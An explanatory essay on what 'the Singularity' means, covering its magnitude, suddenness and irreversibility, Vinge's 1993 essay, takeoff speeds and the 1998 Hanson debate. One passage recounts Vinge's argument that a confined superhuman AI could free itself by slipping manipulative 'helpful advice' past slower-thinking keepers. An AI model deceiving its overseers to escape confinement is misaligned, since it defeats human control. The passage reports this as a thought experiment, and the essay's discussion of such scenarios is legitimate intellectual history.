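# What "the Singularity" means: how profound, how sudden and how irreversible a change

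## The word "Singularity" and the three questions it raises

The Singularity, or technological singularity, is a hypothetical break in history caused by technology. Most people who expect one think the cause will be superintelligence, meaning a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. Such a mind might be a computer program, or a person whose brain works far better thanks to biology or a link to computers. In many accounts, a posthuman world follows. Its leading inhabitants would descend from humans, or owe their existence to them, but would no longer be human in mind or way of life.

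The idea spread mainly through the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The word has since gained so many meanings that two people can agree a Singularity is coming while one expects decades of very fast growth and the other expects humans to lose control over a single week.

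### Singularities in mathematics and physics

Mathematicians call a point singular when a rule that holds all around it fails there. The function 1/x has a singularity at zero because division by zero is undefined, and close to zero its values grow past any bound. The absolute value of x (x without any minus sign) also has a singularity at zero, but nothing there is infinite. Its graph is a V, with a slope of −1 to the left of zero, a slope of +1 to the right, and no slope at zero itself.

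Popular accounts tend to mention singularities like the one in 1/x and leave out those like the corner of a V-shaped graph. The SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity*, for instance, describes a mathematical singularity as a point where a graphed equation veers off towards infinity. Vinge used the term more broadly. In slides for a talk, Vinge (2005) explained the analogy as the loss of some regularity property, and added that nothing need become infinite.

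Physicists use "singularity" for a breakdown in spacetime. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), their most widely accepted test is whether spacetime contains a path that ends after a traveller has followed it for a finite time. The strength of gravity may grow without limit along such a path, but the test does not require it. Many physicists take a predicted singularity as a sign that the theory has stopped describing nature properly. Vinge meant something close to this in 1993 when he wrote of a point where "our models must be discarded".

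A typical black hole has a singularity at its centre and an event horizon around it, and writers on technology borrow from both, often without saying which. No signal from inside the horizon gets out, and nothing that crosses it comes back. A person falling through would notice nothing unusual and could not locate the horizon by any local measurement. The historical counterparts would be a future that nobody can see into, a change that nobody can undo, and a threshold that people cross without noticing. A black hole has all three properties, but a change in society might have any one of them without the others.

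The name has caused some confusion. In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), Anders Sandberg complained that people assume a mathematical infinity must be involved and then dismiss the whole idea as unphysical. Some growth equations do reach infinity at a definite date, which is called a finite-time singularity. Sandberg thinks such an equation can still fit the present well, and that the infinity marks the point where something outside the model has to take over.

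### Ulam's report of a conversation

The first known use of the word "singularity" about technology is in an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. His friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote it for the American Mathematical Society. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. These trends made it look as though humanity was nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

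It is not certain whether Ulam or von Neumann chose the word "singularity". Later writers often print this sentence as von Neumann's own words, but Ulam put no quotation marks around it, although he did put them around a remark of von Neumann's in the sentence before. In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function approaches no single value, not even infinity. The phrase may have been a mathematicians' joke, or "essential" may have been there only for emphasis.

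Von Neumann's idea did not involve superhuman minds. His 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, in the passage reproduced in *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology*, attributed the crisis to the speed of progress, its probable further acceleration, and the fact that its effects had become worldwide. He argued that people had coped with earlier acceleration by spreading their activities over a wider area, and that they were running out of area. Vinge remarked in 1993 that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the Singularity, and without it the world would get only "a glut of technical riches".

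### Magnitude: how much changes

In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil defined the Singularity as technological change so fast, and with such deep effects, that human life will be "irreversibly transformed". *What is the Singularity?*, a Transpolitica book chapter by the futurist David Wood, quotes this definition. It makes separate claims about speed, depth and permanence, and each of these terms can mean several things.

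One question is how deep, or large, the change would be. On the most modest reading, the world produces more and people grow richer, but society works much as before. Vinge's glut of riches would be a change of this kind.

A larger change would produce a different kind of society. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate the difference with historical examples. Electricity altered daily life in nearly every sector, but they judge that it did not by itself change the nature of civilisation as farming did, when hunter-gatherers became large settled populations. It also changed long-run trends in wealth and well-being less sharply than the industrial revolution did. Nuclear weapons, another of their examples, transformed warfare and international relations but had far fewer economic uses than electricity. These examples raise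 the question of what would change, as well as how much.

On the most extreme reading, the Singularity leads to a society that we could not understand. This is usually called a prediction horizon, a point beyond which people living before it cannot foresee or understand events. But people can sometimes understand things they could not have foreseen. A medieval farmer could not have foreseen air travel but could have followed an explanation of it, whereas a dog could not understand a mortgage however it was explained. Vinge compares the Singularity to the rise of humankind among the animals, which suggests that we would be in the dog's position.

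Unpredictability alone is a weak criterion for the Singularity. The SF Encyclopedia notes that some people argue a version of the Singularity has already happened, because earlier cultures could not have predicted life with the internet and mobile phones. An event can also be unpredictable without changing much. In 1873 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote of "singular points", such as a rock balanced on a mountainside, where an influence too small to notice decides the outcome. Nobody can predict which valley the rock will roll into, but both valleys may be quite ordinary. In Wood's contrasting example, a nuclear bomb is wired to the decay of a radioactive atom, so people can predict the devastation but not when it will happen.

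### Suddenness: how fast it comes

A change may be sudden because it starts abruptly, because it is over quickly, or because something grows at a high rate. A change can easily be sudden in one of these senses but not in another. An economy that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, but if its growth rate had risen gradually over several decades, nobody could name the day the change began. The nuclear age began abruptly, with one test explosion in July 1945, but the build-up of arsenals then took decades.

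People who write about AI discuss suddenness in terms of "takeoff", the transition to superintelligence. *AI Takeoff*, an entry on LessWrong, a web forum that has hosted much of the debate, defines takeoff as the period from when an AI reaches a threshold, often human-level ability, to when it is superintelligent and able to control the fate of civilisation. A soft takeoff lasts years or decades, and a hard one minutes, days or months. Vinge's 2005 slides limit a hard takeoff to perhaps less than 100 hours and add the condition that it has no obvious precursors. Vinge thought people might still be arguing about when a soft takeoff had begun and ended.

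In common usage, a hard takeoff takes hours to months and gives little warning, while a soft takeoff takes years or decades. This definition of a hard takeoff combines short duration with little warning, but one can occur without the other. A transition could take three weeks and surprise nobody if the signs had been clear for years.

"Slow takeoff" is a worse phrase. Many researchers use "slow" to mean smooth, but a smooth takeoff may well finish at an earlier date than a sharp one, because AI is already speeding up research before it reaches the threshold. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* makes this complaint and suggests "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", instead.

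### Irreversibility: whether anyone could undo it

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the most usable definition of irreversibility. They call a change irreversible if its effects last a long time, revoking it would be impossible or enormously expensive, and it has created, damaged or eliminated something irreplaceable. Since nobody can be sure that a change is irreversible in theory, they settle for "practically irreversible", meaning that once the change has occurred, no group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse it.

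A change can become irreversible in several ways. People may come to depend on a technology such as electricity, whose removal would now very likely kill great numbers of people by disrupting healthcare and trade. Knowledge can also persist, so warfare can never again be what it was before anyone knew how to build a nuclear weapon. Sometimes the cause is only habit, as with the QWERTY keyboard, which was patented in 1878 and which most of the world still uses, so an irreversible change isn't necessarily an important one. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call this kind of persistence "lock-in". In writing about the far future, the term usually refers to something stronger, a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, that becomes able to last indefinitely.

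People often confuse irreversibility with two other claims, that nobody can prevent the change and that nobody can halt it once it has begun. Vinge made both claims in 1993. He argued that automation's economic and military advantages are so great that a ban only ensures someone else gets there first, and he described the event itself as a runaway "beyond any hope of control". We can't infer from either claim whether the result is permanent. Nobody can prevent or halt a great river flood, but the water has gone down a month later. The extinction of the passenger pigeon is permanent, even though hunters killed off the bird over several decades and could have stopped during most of that time.

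The spread of farming shows that a change can be deep and permanent without being fast. According to Fort (2015), in *Demic and cultural diffusion propagated the Neolithic transition across different regions*, farming began to spread from the Near East into Europe about 9,000 years ago and reached Northern Europe about 3,500 years later, around 5,500 years ago. Fort used the dates of about 900 archaeological sites to map the speed of the advance. In Northern Europe, in the Alps and west of the Black Sea, farming spread at under 0.66 kilometres a year, or less than 17 kilometres in a 25-year generation.

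Few changes have been more profound than the spread of farming. *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* lists effects on economies, population size, ancestry, language and the structure of society, along with a decline in health from poorer nutrition and more disease. The farmers' descendants could not have gone back to foraging once there were far more of them than wild food could support. How sudden the change seemed would have depended on the scale at which it was seen. Farmers may have arrived in a single valley within a few years, and to the foragers who lived there it could have looked like a hard takeoff.

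### Two attempts to sort the meanings

In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky divided Singularity thinking into three schools, each with a "core" claim and a bolder "strong" one.

- Accelerating Change. The core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, from which one can predict the arrival of new technologies with fair precision.
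- Event Horizon. The core claim is that minds smarter than ours will make a future different in kind from the present. The strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because to know what a superhuman mind would do you would have to be at least as smart yourself.
- Intelligence Explosion, an idea from the statistician I. J. Good. The core claim is that intelligence produces technology, and technology that improves intelligence closes the loop. The strong claim is that each improvement sets off more than one further improvement on average, so that the process races to superintelligence at the speed of electronics rather than of neurons.

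The core claims support one another. If change accelerates, smarter minds arrive sooner; if they arrive, they can speed up the work that produced them; and a world with such minds would be strange to us. The strong claims, however, conflict. Yudkowsky's example is someone who extends today's curve of computing power past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. That forecast contradicts both the Event Horizon school, which thinks nobody can outguess such a mind, and the Intelligence Explosion school, which expects the pace of progress to jump. Those two schools conflict less with each other, because someone can expect superintelligence to come quickly and still have no idea what it will do, provided "absolutely unpredictable" is not taken quite literally. Yudkowsky was not neutral, since he listed himself among the advocates of the Intelligence Explosion.

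Sandberg's 2010 list is longer, with nine meanings drawn from the literature. The left-hand column here sorts meanings by the question they answer, which Sandberg did not do.

| Question | Meaning | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | Emergence of superintelligence | Minds smarter than human ones come into existence |
| Magnitude | Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict |
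| Magnitude | Phase transition | Society shifts to new forms of organisation; posthumans or AIs might succeed humanity |
| Suddenness | Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it |
| Suddenness | Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology |
| Suddenness | Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop |
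| Suddenness | Inflexion point | Growth on an S-shaped curve stops speeding up and begins to slow down |
| Suddenness | Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field becomes infinite in a finite time |
| Both | Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings larger payoffs and more instability, until a crisis changes how the system behaves |

Sandberg doubted that more than a few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible. The inflexion point, nearly the opposite idea, is when progress starts to slow down. Yudkowsky had already objected that this meaning is only a definition and gives no reason why the moment should matter. Sandberg also noted that a Singularity might be local, with one small group or machine pulling ahead, or global, with the whole economy moving together. And "fast" might refer to the timescale of computers, of hardware development, of human lives or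 of history.

No row in the table covers irreversibility. The phase transition comes closest, but melted ice can freeze again. Yudkowsky's schools also leave out irreversibility, as does Wood's own definition, which requires a radical discontinuity, triggered by AIs smarter than humans, that lasts at most about a decade and has outcomes nobody can foresee. Kurzweil's definition does include the word "irreversibly". But a change can be fast and deep without being permanent, so anyone who claims permanence needs a separate argument for it.

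## Vinge in 1993: superhuman minds and the end of the human era

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University while writing science fiction. In a 2001 interview with the magazine Locus, he recalled a 1982 scientific panel where it occurred to him that a human-equivalent machine would very soon make everything different. The creative drive would no longer come from people, so whatever came next would be in some sense unknowable. He first used the term "technological singularity" on that panel, and in January 1983 he published a 900-word column about it in the science and science fiction magazine Omni.

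In the column Vinge compared the change to the "knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", because nobody could see into it. He thought it already troubled science-fiction writers, who could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. To set a story more than a century ahead, they needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. About ten years later he worked the idea out at length for a talk NASA had asked him to give.

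### Four routes and a range of dates

Vinge gave the talk, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, in March 1993. In it Vinge listed four ways in which technology might produce a mind greater than a human one:

- Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network "wakes up", together with its users, as a superhuman entity.
- The links between people and computers grow so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
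- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge was more confident because there were several routes and only one has to work. The first three depend largely on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, and he extended that trend to forecast superhuman intelligence within thirty years, by 2023. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

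You can date the Singularity from a hardware trend only if you know how much hardware a mind needs, and in 1993 nobody did. Vinge described a 1992 workshop on thinking machines where estimates varied widely. A minority thought the largest computers of the time were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. In *Who's Afraid of First Movers?*, Vinge (2012) called both the hardware trend and the estimates of the brain's power "highly dubious" as a way of dating the Singularity. He added that nobody had a good idea of the software either.

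Vinge nevertheless still found the range reasonable in his 2003 comments on the essay, which were included in a reprint, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013). He also told an AI conference that he stood by it (Vinge, 2010). He died in March 2024, more than six years before the end of the range.

Vinge thought that routes through human beings, which he called "intelligence amplification", were very likely easier than the AI project people usually imagine leading to the Singularity. He argued that the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans, so building on ourselves ought to be simpler than working out what we are and then building machines to match. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He suggested letting teams of humans and computers into chess tournaments, and he thought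 the internet might bring on the Singularity before anything else.

### How large a change

Vinge compared the Singularity to the rise of humankind because he thought both made problem-solving much faster. Animals adapt to problems and even invent things, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests each variation on living creatures, so that the world "acts as its own simulator". Humans can run the trial in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A species that moves somewhere cold may need many generations to evolve thicker fur, while a person can think of wearing another animal's fur. Vinge argued that minds running such simulations at much higher speeds would be as different from us as we are from the lower animals. He thought developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably come in the next century.

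That argument is about speed, which Vinge thought was the less important difference. He used "weak superhumanity" for a human-like mind that runs faster, and "strong superhumanity" for a mind that is better in kind. A weakly superhuman mind would still be formidable. If it ran a million times faster than its keepers, it would do a year of thinking in about 32 seconds of their time. But Vinge expected it to burn out in a few weeks of outside time, or about 57,000 years of thought if it lasted three weeks. He didn't say why. Elsewhere in the essay, though, he argued that a mind whose capacity never grows would come to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, and a mind running a million times faster would go through three thousand years in about 26 hours.

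Vinge illustrated the limits of speed by asking the reader to imagine a dog's mind running very fast: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He thought not, unless someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. The example illustrates the gap between dogs and people well, but it can't establish that a similar gap exists between people and superhuman minds. Vinge conceded it was hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like, and wrote only that the difference "appears to be profound". Even so, he believed that the best guesses about the world after the Singularity would come from thinking about strong superhumanity, and that most speculation had been based on the weak kind.

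This is why he held that superhuman minds, rather than riches, were the essence of the Singularity. People stay in charge of new wealth, but a superhuman machine, he wrote, would not be humankind's tool "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits ...". I. J. Good, whose account of an intelligence explosion Vinge quoted at length, had hoped for a machine docile enough to explain how to control it. Vinge thought Good had understood that the process would run away but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. In 2010 Vinge again distinguished the Singularity from the farming and industrial revolutions because after it "the intelligence of the top players" would be beyond ours.

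Vinge also meant that we could not understand the world after the Singularity, which is a stronger claim than that we could not predict it. As he remarked in 2012, the future is unpredictable anyway. He claimed that if a friend travelled past the Singularity, came back and described it, we still would not understand. Critics disputed this claim in a 1998 debate. In 2007 Vinge compared our position to that of a flatworm faced with opera.

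Moravec answered this claim as early as 1982, on a river boat in Pittsburgh with Vinge, probably just after the panel where Vinge proposed the term. Moravec said that if you improved your own intelligence in step with the hardware, you would "ride the curve", and the passage beyond human intelligence would be smooth and comprehensible throughout. He added that he intended to do so. On this view, Vinge's claim still holds for people who don't improve their intelligence, but the prediction horizon depends on the observer's own intelligence. Vinge's 1993 wording allows for that, since he described the change as a throwing away of all the previous rules "from the human point of view".

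### How sudden a change

Vinge expected the Singularity to arrive faster than any previous technical revolution, because greater-than-human minds would speed up progress and might well create still more intelligent minds "on a still-shorter time scale". He also thought the triggering event would probably take people by surprise, perhaps even the researchers responsible. He imagined them protesting that all their previous models had been catatonic and that they had only been tweaking some parameters.

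Vinge then gave his timescale by asking, "And what happens a month or two (or a day or two) after that?" He answered that he could offer only analogies, chiefly the rise of humankind, and that "we will be in the Post-Human era". He said he would be more comfortable watching these events from a thousand years away than from twenty.

Vinge still expected plenty of general warning, and he listed symptoms to look for in the decades beforehand. Automation would take over increasingly high-level work, leaving a shrinking elite to do anything truly productive, and mass technological unemployment would finally arrive. Radical ideas would also spread faster. When he began writing, a new idea took decades to spread through the culture. By 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months, though he admitted he might be losing his imagination with age. So he expected the Singularity to approach visibly over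 decades and begin at a time nobody could predict, with a transition that might be over in days.

The analogy with the rise of humankind is the weak point. It may be a fair measure of how much would change, but that rise took far longer than a month or two. Vinge based the short timescale on runaway self-improvement, and he did not work out how long each round of improvement would take or what might slow it down. In a 2008 essay that Gizmodo excerpted, he added the example of Slammer, a computer worm that spread across the internet within minutes in 2003. Slammer showed how fast software can copy itself, but it is not evidence of how fast software can make itself more intelligent.

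By 2010 Vinge preferred to compare the Singularity to the Cambrian Explosion, when a great variety of complex animals appeared about half a billion years ago. That took millions of years, but he suggested that the coming era might see as much variety and change "in decades". The new comparison suggests many kinds of mind appearing side by side, rather than a single species pulling away from the rest as in his earlier one. It is also more compatible with a slower transition than the one he described in 1993.

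### Preventing it, shaping it and undoing it

Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He thought competition would bring it about even if every government in the world understood the danger and was in deadly fear of it, because a ban would only let a rival get there first.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, had proposed that people build superhuman machines but confine them and examine their results before using them. Vinge did not think confinement could work. He asked readers to imagine themselves locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over several years of your time, or a few minutes of theirs, you could surely come up with some "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. The other option was to build rules into the machine's mind, like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics.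 Vinge argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would lead people to build the more dangerous kind.

Vinge argued that nobody can prevent the event, but he insisted that people could still influence how it begins. "Even the largest avalanche is triggered by small things", he wrote, and since we are the ones who set it off, we have some freedom to choose the starting conditions. The two claims are compatible because competition may determine whether someone builds a superhuman mind without determining who builds it, how or for what purpose. But Vinge recognized that we may have no idea which small push is the right one.

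Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would be a safe way to steer the Singularity, but he was disappointed. One reader of a draft pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge also argued that millions of years of evolution have made humans treat competition as deadly, and that a creature built from scratch might be much more benign. He was sure only that these projects might give people more options.

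Vinge did not discuss in the essay whether anyone could reverse the Singularity afterwards. His comparison with humankind weakly suggests that it would be permanent, because other animals have not managed to undo our rise. Human extinction, which he thought possible, would certainly be permanent, but the successors' rule might not be. In 2010 Vinge argued that machines might never overcome some of their deficiencies compared with living things, and that posthuman minds should be glad to have ordinary humans around as an "all-purpose backup", since disasters can happen to any kind of being. People could serve as a backup only if the posthuman order could collapse. That collapse would come from within, though, and he never described a way for humans to cause it deliberately.

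### The society that comes after

Vinge described a bad version of the posthuman world and a good one. In the bad one, humans might be extinct, though he did not think this was necessarily the most frightening outcome. A superhuman mind would probably consist of many parts, some of them very competent, and it would have uses for parts of about human intelligence. Some of these might only process signals and would be "more like whales than humans". Others might seem very human, except for a single-minded dedication that would put them in a mental hospital today. These could be the closest thing to people left. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge told an audience of programmers that he still thought it very likely that plenty of unpleasant jobs would remain for creatures of roughly human intelligence.

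Vinge described a good version of the Singularity by asking what people would choose if they could have their most extravagant hopes. Humans would become their own successors, and remembering their origins would soften any injustice. Those who preferred to stay as they were would be treated kindly, and might even be allowed to feel like masters of godlike slaves. Anyone could live for as long as the universe could be made to last.

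To live indefinitely without repeating itself like a tape loop, a mind has to keep growing. Vinge wondered what fellow-feeling a mind that had grown enough could have with the soul it started as. The later being would contain everything the original was, and vastly more. So even for a person who survived the Singularity, that being would be something like a descendant rather than a future self.

Vinge also expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate at many different rates, some far higher than speech. Speech and writing carry very little information per second compared with what goes on inside a brain, and this bottleneck helps to keep people distinct from one another. At higher rates, pieces of a self could be copied and merged, and a self could grow or shrink to fit the problem it was working on. Someone might be a separate mind at one moment and part of a much larger one a few hours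 later, so it would be hard to say how many people there were or which of them had made a particular promise.

Vinge wrote that this future looks from one angle like a happy dream of a place where we can truly know one another, and from another a lot like the worst case. In both versions, something of about human size becomes part of something larger. He concluded that the new era would not fit "the classical frame of good and evil", which assumes isolated, unchanging minds with only thin connections between them.

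Vinge did not think ethics would disappear, and he tentatively offered two ideas about what might replace the old ethical framework. The first was a rule he attributed to Good: treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. Most of Vinge's friends did not believe in it, and he admitted it was hard to say what a superior being would gain by following it. The second was that people might define the self by the bandwidth of its connections, so that anything you exchange thoughts with quickly enough counts as part of you. He added that much of what we value, such as knowledge and memory, "need never be lost".

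Vinge described the world after the Singularity in detail despite having called it unintelligible, and he was aware of the problem. In the slides for his USENIX talk, he introduced a list of speculations about life in that world with the words "A tadpole speculates on wetlands management". His sketch is best read as a set of inferences from one assumption, that minds will be able to copy, merge and share thoughts at high speed. From it we can learn why ordinary ideas about persons would break down, but very little about how anyone would spend their time.

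### A novel that leaves out the event

Vinge had already written a novel about people who miss the Singularity, *Marooned in Realtime* (1986). Its plot depends on "bobbles", mirrored spheres inside which time stands still. In the twenty-third century everyone outside the bobbles vanishes. Those who were inside come out to an empty planet, and some of them travel forward together in bobbles, collecting other survivors until there are enough people to form a community. About fifty million years later, someone shuts one of the group's leaders out of the bobble, and she lives out her life alone on Earth while the others skip ahead. A policeman from an earlier period has to find out who did it. In Reactor's *Murder in deep time* (2009), the novelist Jo Walton wrote that the stranded woman's diary is what makes the book worth rereading.

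The larger mystery is where everyone else went. The *Introduction* to *Singularities* (2013), a book about technology and science fiction, lists the characters' theories, including alien invasion, ecological collapse and nuclear war. One character argues that it is absurd to speak of an extinction. The character says that by 2200 people could increase human intelligence, and that by about 2250 they could probably achieve any goal that could be stated without contradiction. Fifty years later there would still be goals and striving, "but not what we could understand".

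Nobody in the book witnesses the event or proves the theory. One survivor has spent thousands of years exploring the galaxy and has found two other civilisations that vanished in much the same way, but no proof of the cause. The closest the reader gets is the technology of the last people to enter bobbles before the disappearance. Progress had become so fast by then that even those who left at slightly different dates have noticeably different equipment.

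The gap in the story follows from Vinge's view that the Singularity would be unintelligible. It also solved the plotting problem he had raised in Omni, because the bobbles carry ordinary human characters past the Singularity without requiring him to describe it. In his 2003 comments on the essay, Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers had a "bag of tricks" for denying that superhuman machines were possible or for keeping them at a safe distance from the plot.

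The novel shouldn't be read as Vinge's forecast, because it puts the Singularity about two centuries later than the essay does, after generations of progress. The mass disappearance is also specific to the novel. In the essay's best case, some unaltered humans still live alongside their successors.

### Hard and soft takeoffs

In 1993 Vinge considered only a fast transition. His 2003 comments added a second possibility, and by 2005 he was treating the speed of the transition as an open question whose answer mattered a great deal. His figures also changed somewhat.

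| Statement | Fast version | Slow version |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 essay | Posthuman era within a month or two, or a day or two | Not discussed |
| 2003 comments | A few hundred hours | Decades, perhaps more than a century |
| April 2005 talk | A few days, or a few hours | Years |
| September 2005 talk | Perhaps less than 100 hours | Years, with the start and end open to debate |

In the September talk, Vinge sorted other writers' work by how fast they imagined the change. He put Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, Moravec's *Robot* and Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* under soft takeoff. His example of a hard takeoff was Greg Bear's 1983 story "Blood Music", in which a researcher's engineered cells become intelligent and the world changes within hours.

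Vinge thought a hard takeoff was plausible and even likely, and he called it a "Very Bad Thing". It would come on like an earthquake, quite possibly beyond any rational planning. He listed several ways one might start, including an innocent experiment and an accidental marketing coup. The one he had called most nightmarish in 2003 was an arms race between two states, each with its own Manhattan Project for superhuman power. He imagined decades' worth of espionage squeezed into the last few hours of the race, with both sides surrendering all human judgement to some very destructive goals.

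Vinge saw many reasons to be hopeful about a soft takeoff, so trying for a slow one was now a rough answer to the avalanche problem from the essay. He again favoured intelligence amplification, because it might let researchers keep up as the runaway approached and still think about what to do next, though he did not claim it would delay anything.

Vinge's friend Mike Gannis objected that people are evolved creatures with "millions of years of bloody baggage", and that machines designed from scratch might be much less destructive. Gannis said that if humans were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only himself to go first. Vinge accepted the objection but did not agree that Gannis should go first. He proposed encouraging public research, since nobody could ban secret military research, and spreading the benefits to as many people as possible. By 2012 he thought there was a good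 chance that the first superhuman entity would be humanity itself working through the internet, and that it would be well placed to guide whatever came later.

### If no Singularity comes

Vinge never thought the Singularity was certain. In 1993 he described what people would see if it failed to happen. Hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work that further progress required. There would be some very powerful machines, but nothing would ever "wake up". This would probably look like a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. Vinge noted that the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted a very similar future in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969). Stent himself had written that the development of transhuman intelligence would be enough to overturn his forecast.

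Hardware did not stall on that schedule, and by 2010 Vinge judged it still on track. In his 2003 comments he had already written that the strongest argument against the Singularity was that people might have enough raw computing power and still be unable to organise it into a superhuman mind. He put this as a half-serious law that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same fixed amount of effectiveness, so exponential improvement in hardware would produce only linear improvement in software. There would be no runaway improvement, and programmers would spend centuries maintaining old code.

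Vinge's 2007 talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* explored the possibility that the Singularity never arrives, though he still thought it the most likely outcome short of catastrophe. In this scenario, whose early years he called the "Age of Failed Dreams", larger and larger software projects fail, and customers stop buying faster chips because nobody can use them properly. Manufacturers then slow development, so hardware stagnates even though no physical limit prevents further progress. In 2040, elderly nerds in retirement homes are still asking where the Singularity is.

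He then set out three longer futures, on a scale of tens of thousands of years. In "A Return to MADness", environmental stress helps bring back the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, which ends in disaster within an afternoon. In "The Golden Age", his version of Stent's vision, the population declines peacefully and everyone comes to have a high standard of living. The Long Now Foundation's summary (2007) of the talk puts that population at around three billion. In "The Wheel of Time", civilisation repeatedly collapses in disasters and recovers. Vinge found this cycle much more plausible than the golden age, and he feared that its worst disasters could kill everyone. He mainly recommended building self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, starting with a large cut in the cost of reaching orbit.

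Progress does not stop for good in Vinge's golden age, as it does in Stent's. People would have thousands of years to find the insights they had missed while knowledge was growing faster than their minds could keep up with. He also hoped that they would live much longer and plan for centuries they expected to see. He thought it reasonable to suppose that 20,000 or 50,000 years from now the species "would become something greater" anyway, so humans would have posthuman successors without going through a Singularity.

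## The 1998 debate: how sudden, and how unknowable?

In 1998 Robin Hanson, then a health-policy researcher at Berkeley and later an economist at George Mason University, invited 34 people to criticise Vinge's concept of the Singularity. Hanson explained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about it usually ranged too widely for anyone to examine a single point properly. Thirteen people sent short comments, published online as *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), and Vinge replied to each. For two weeks in September, anyone could then join the discussion on the Extropians email list, whose members hoped to use technology to overcome human limits, including ageing and death.

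Most of the thirteen were friendly to the idea and expected superhuman minds in some form. Vinge noticed that this changed the argument. In earlier conversations people had usually doubted that anyone could build a machine equal to a human, but these critics most often attacked the claim that the world afterwards would be unknowable. Good, Moravec and Drexler, who might have defended a fast transition, were invited but sent no comment.

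### Bostrom's three claims

The philosopher Nick Bostrom complained that "the singularity" meant different things to different authors, and sometimes to the same author on different occasions. Bostrom separated three claims:

- Verticality. At some point in time, technological development becomes extremely fast.
- Superintelligence. Someone creates superhuman artificial intelligence.
- Unpredictability. Beyond some point in time we can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

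Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether they were all part of the definition. Suppose that superintelligence arrives and progress becomes extremely fast, yet people can still predict a good deal. We could then say either that there has been no Singularity, or that there has been one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom called this question purely verbal but worth settling so that people would not talk past one another.

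Vinge answered by reducing his idea to two points. Superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called Verticality "just a plausible side effect" of superintelligence. On this definition, a transition could take a century and still be a Singularity, but even very fast progress wouldn't count without superhuman minds. Nor would there be a Singularity in his sense if people came to understand the new kinds of progress as easily as the old. This definition settles Bostrom's question, but it doesn't require the suddenness that Vinge had written about so dramatically in 1993.

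### From human-level machines to superhuman ones

Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the Extropian movement, had no doubt that people would eventually build human-level AI. But he doubted that superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically, and that everything would then change within a few weeks at most, both of which Vinge seemed to assume.

More granted that engineers could soon speed up a human-level machine, which would give weak superhumanity. But a faster mind would have the same limited imagination and the same trouble with long chains of reasoning, and would still have to wait for experimental results. He argued that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not used it to reach a higher level, and that scientists can make up for a machine's greater speed by dividing the work among many people. He thought speed would make no major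 difference without better ideas about what intelligence is, and that enormous improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

Alexander Chislenko, another commenter, made a similar point about hardware. He argued that if we can already model a small insect's intelligence, a million times more memory and speed will give us "a lot of very fast insects". He also thought people pay most attention to whichever trend is about to peak. They had plotted population, then energy use, then expansion into space, and each time all of history seemed to lead up to that explosion. Vinge agreed that people do this but thought computing was a special case, because there is a plausible connection between powerful hardware and superhuman minds.

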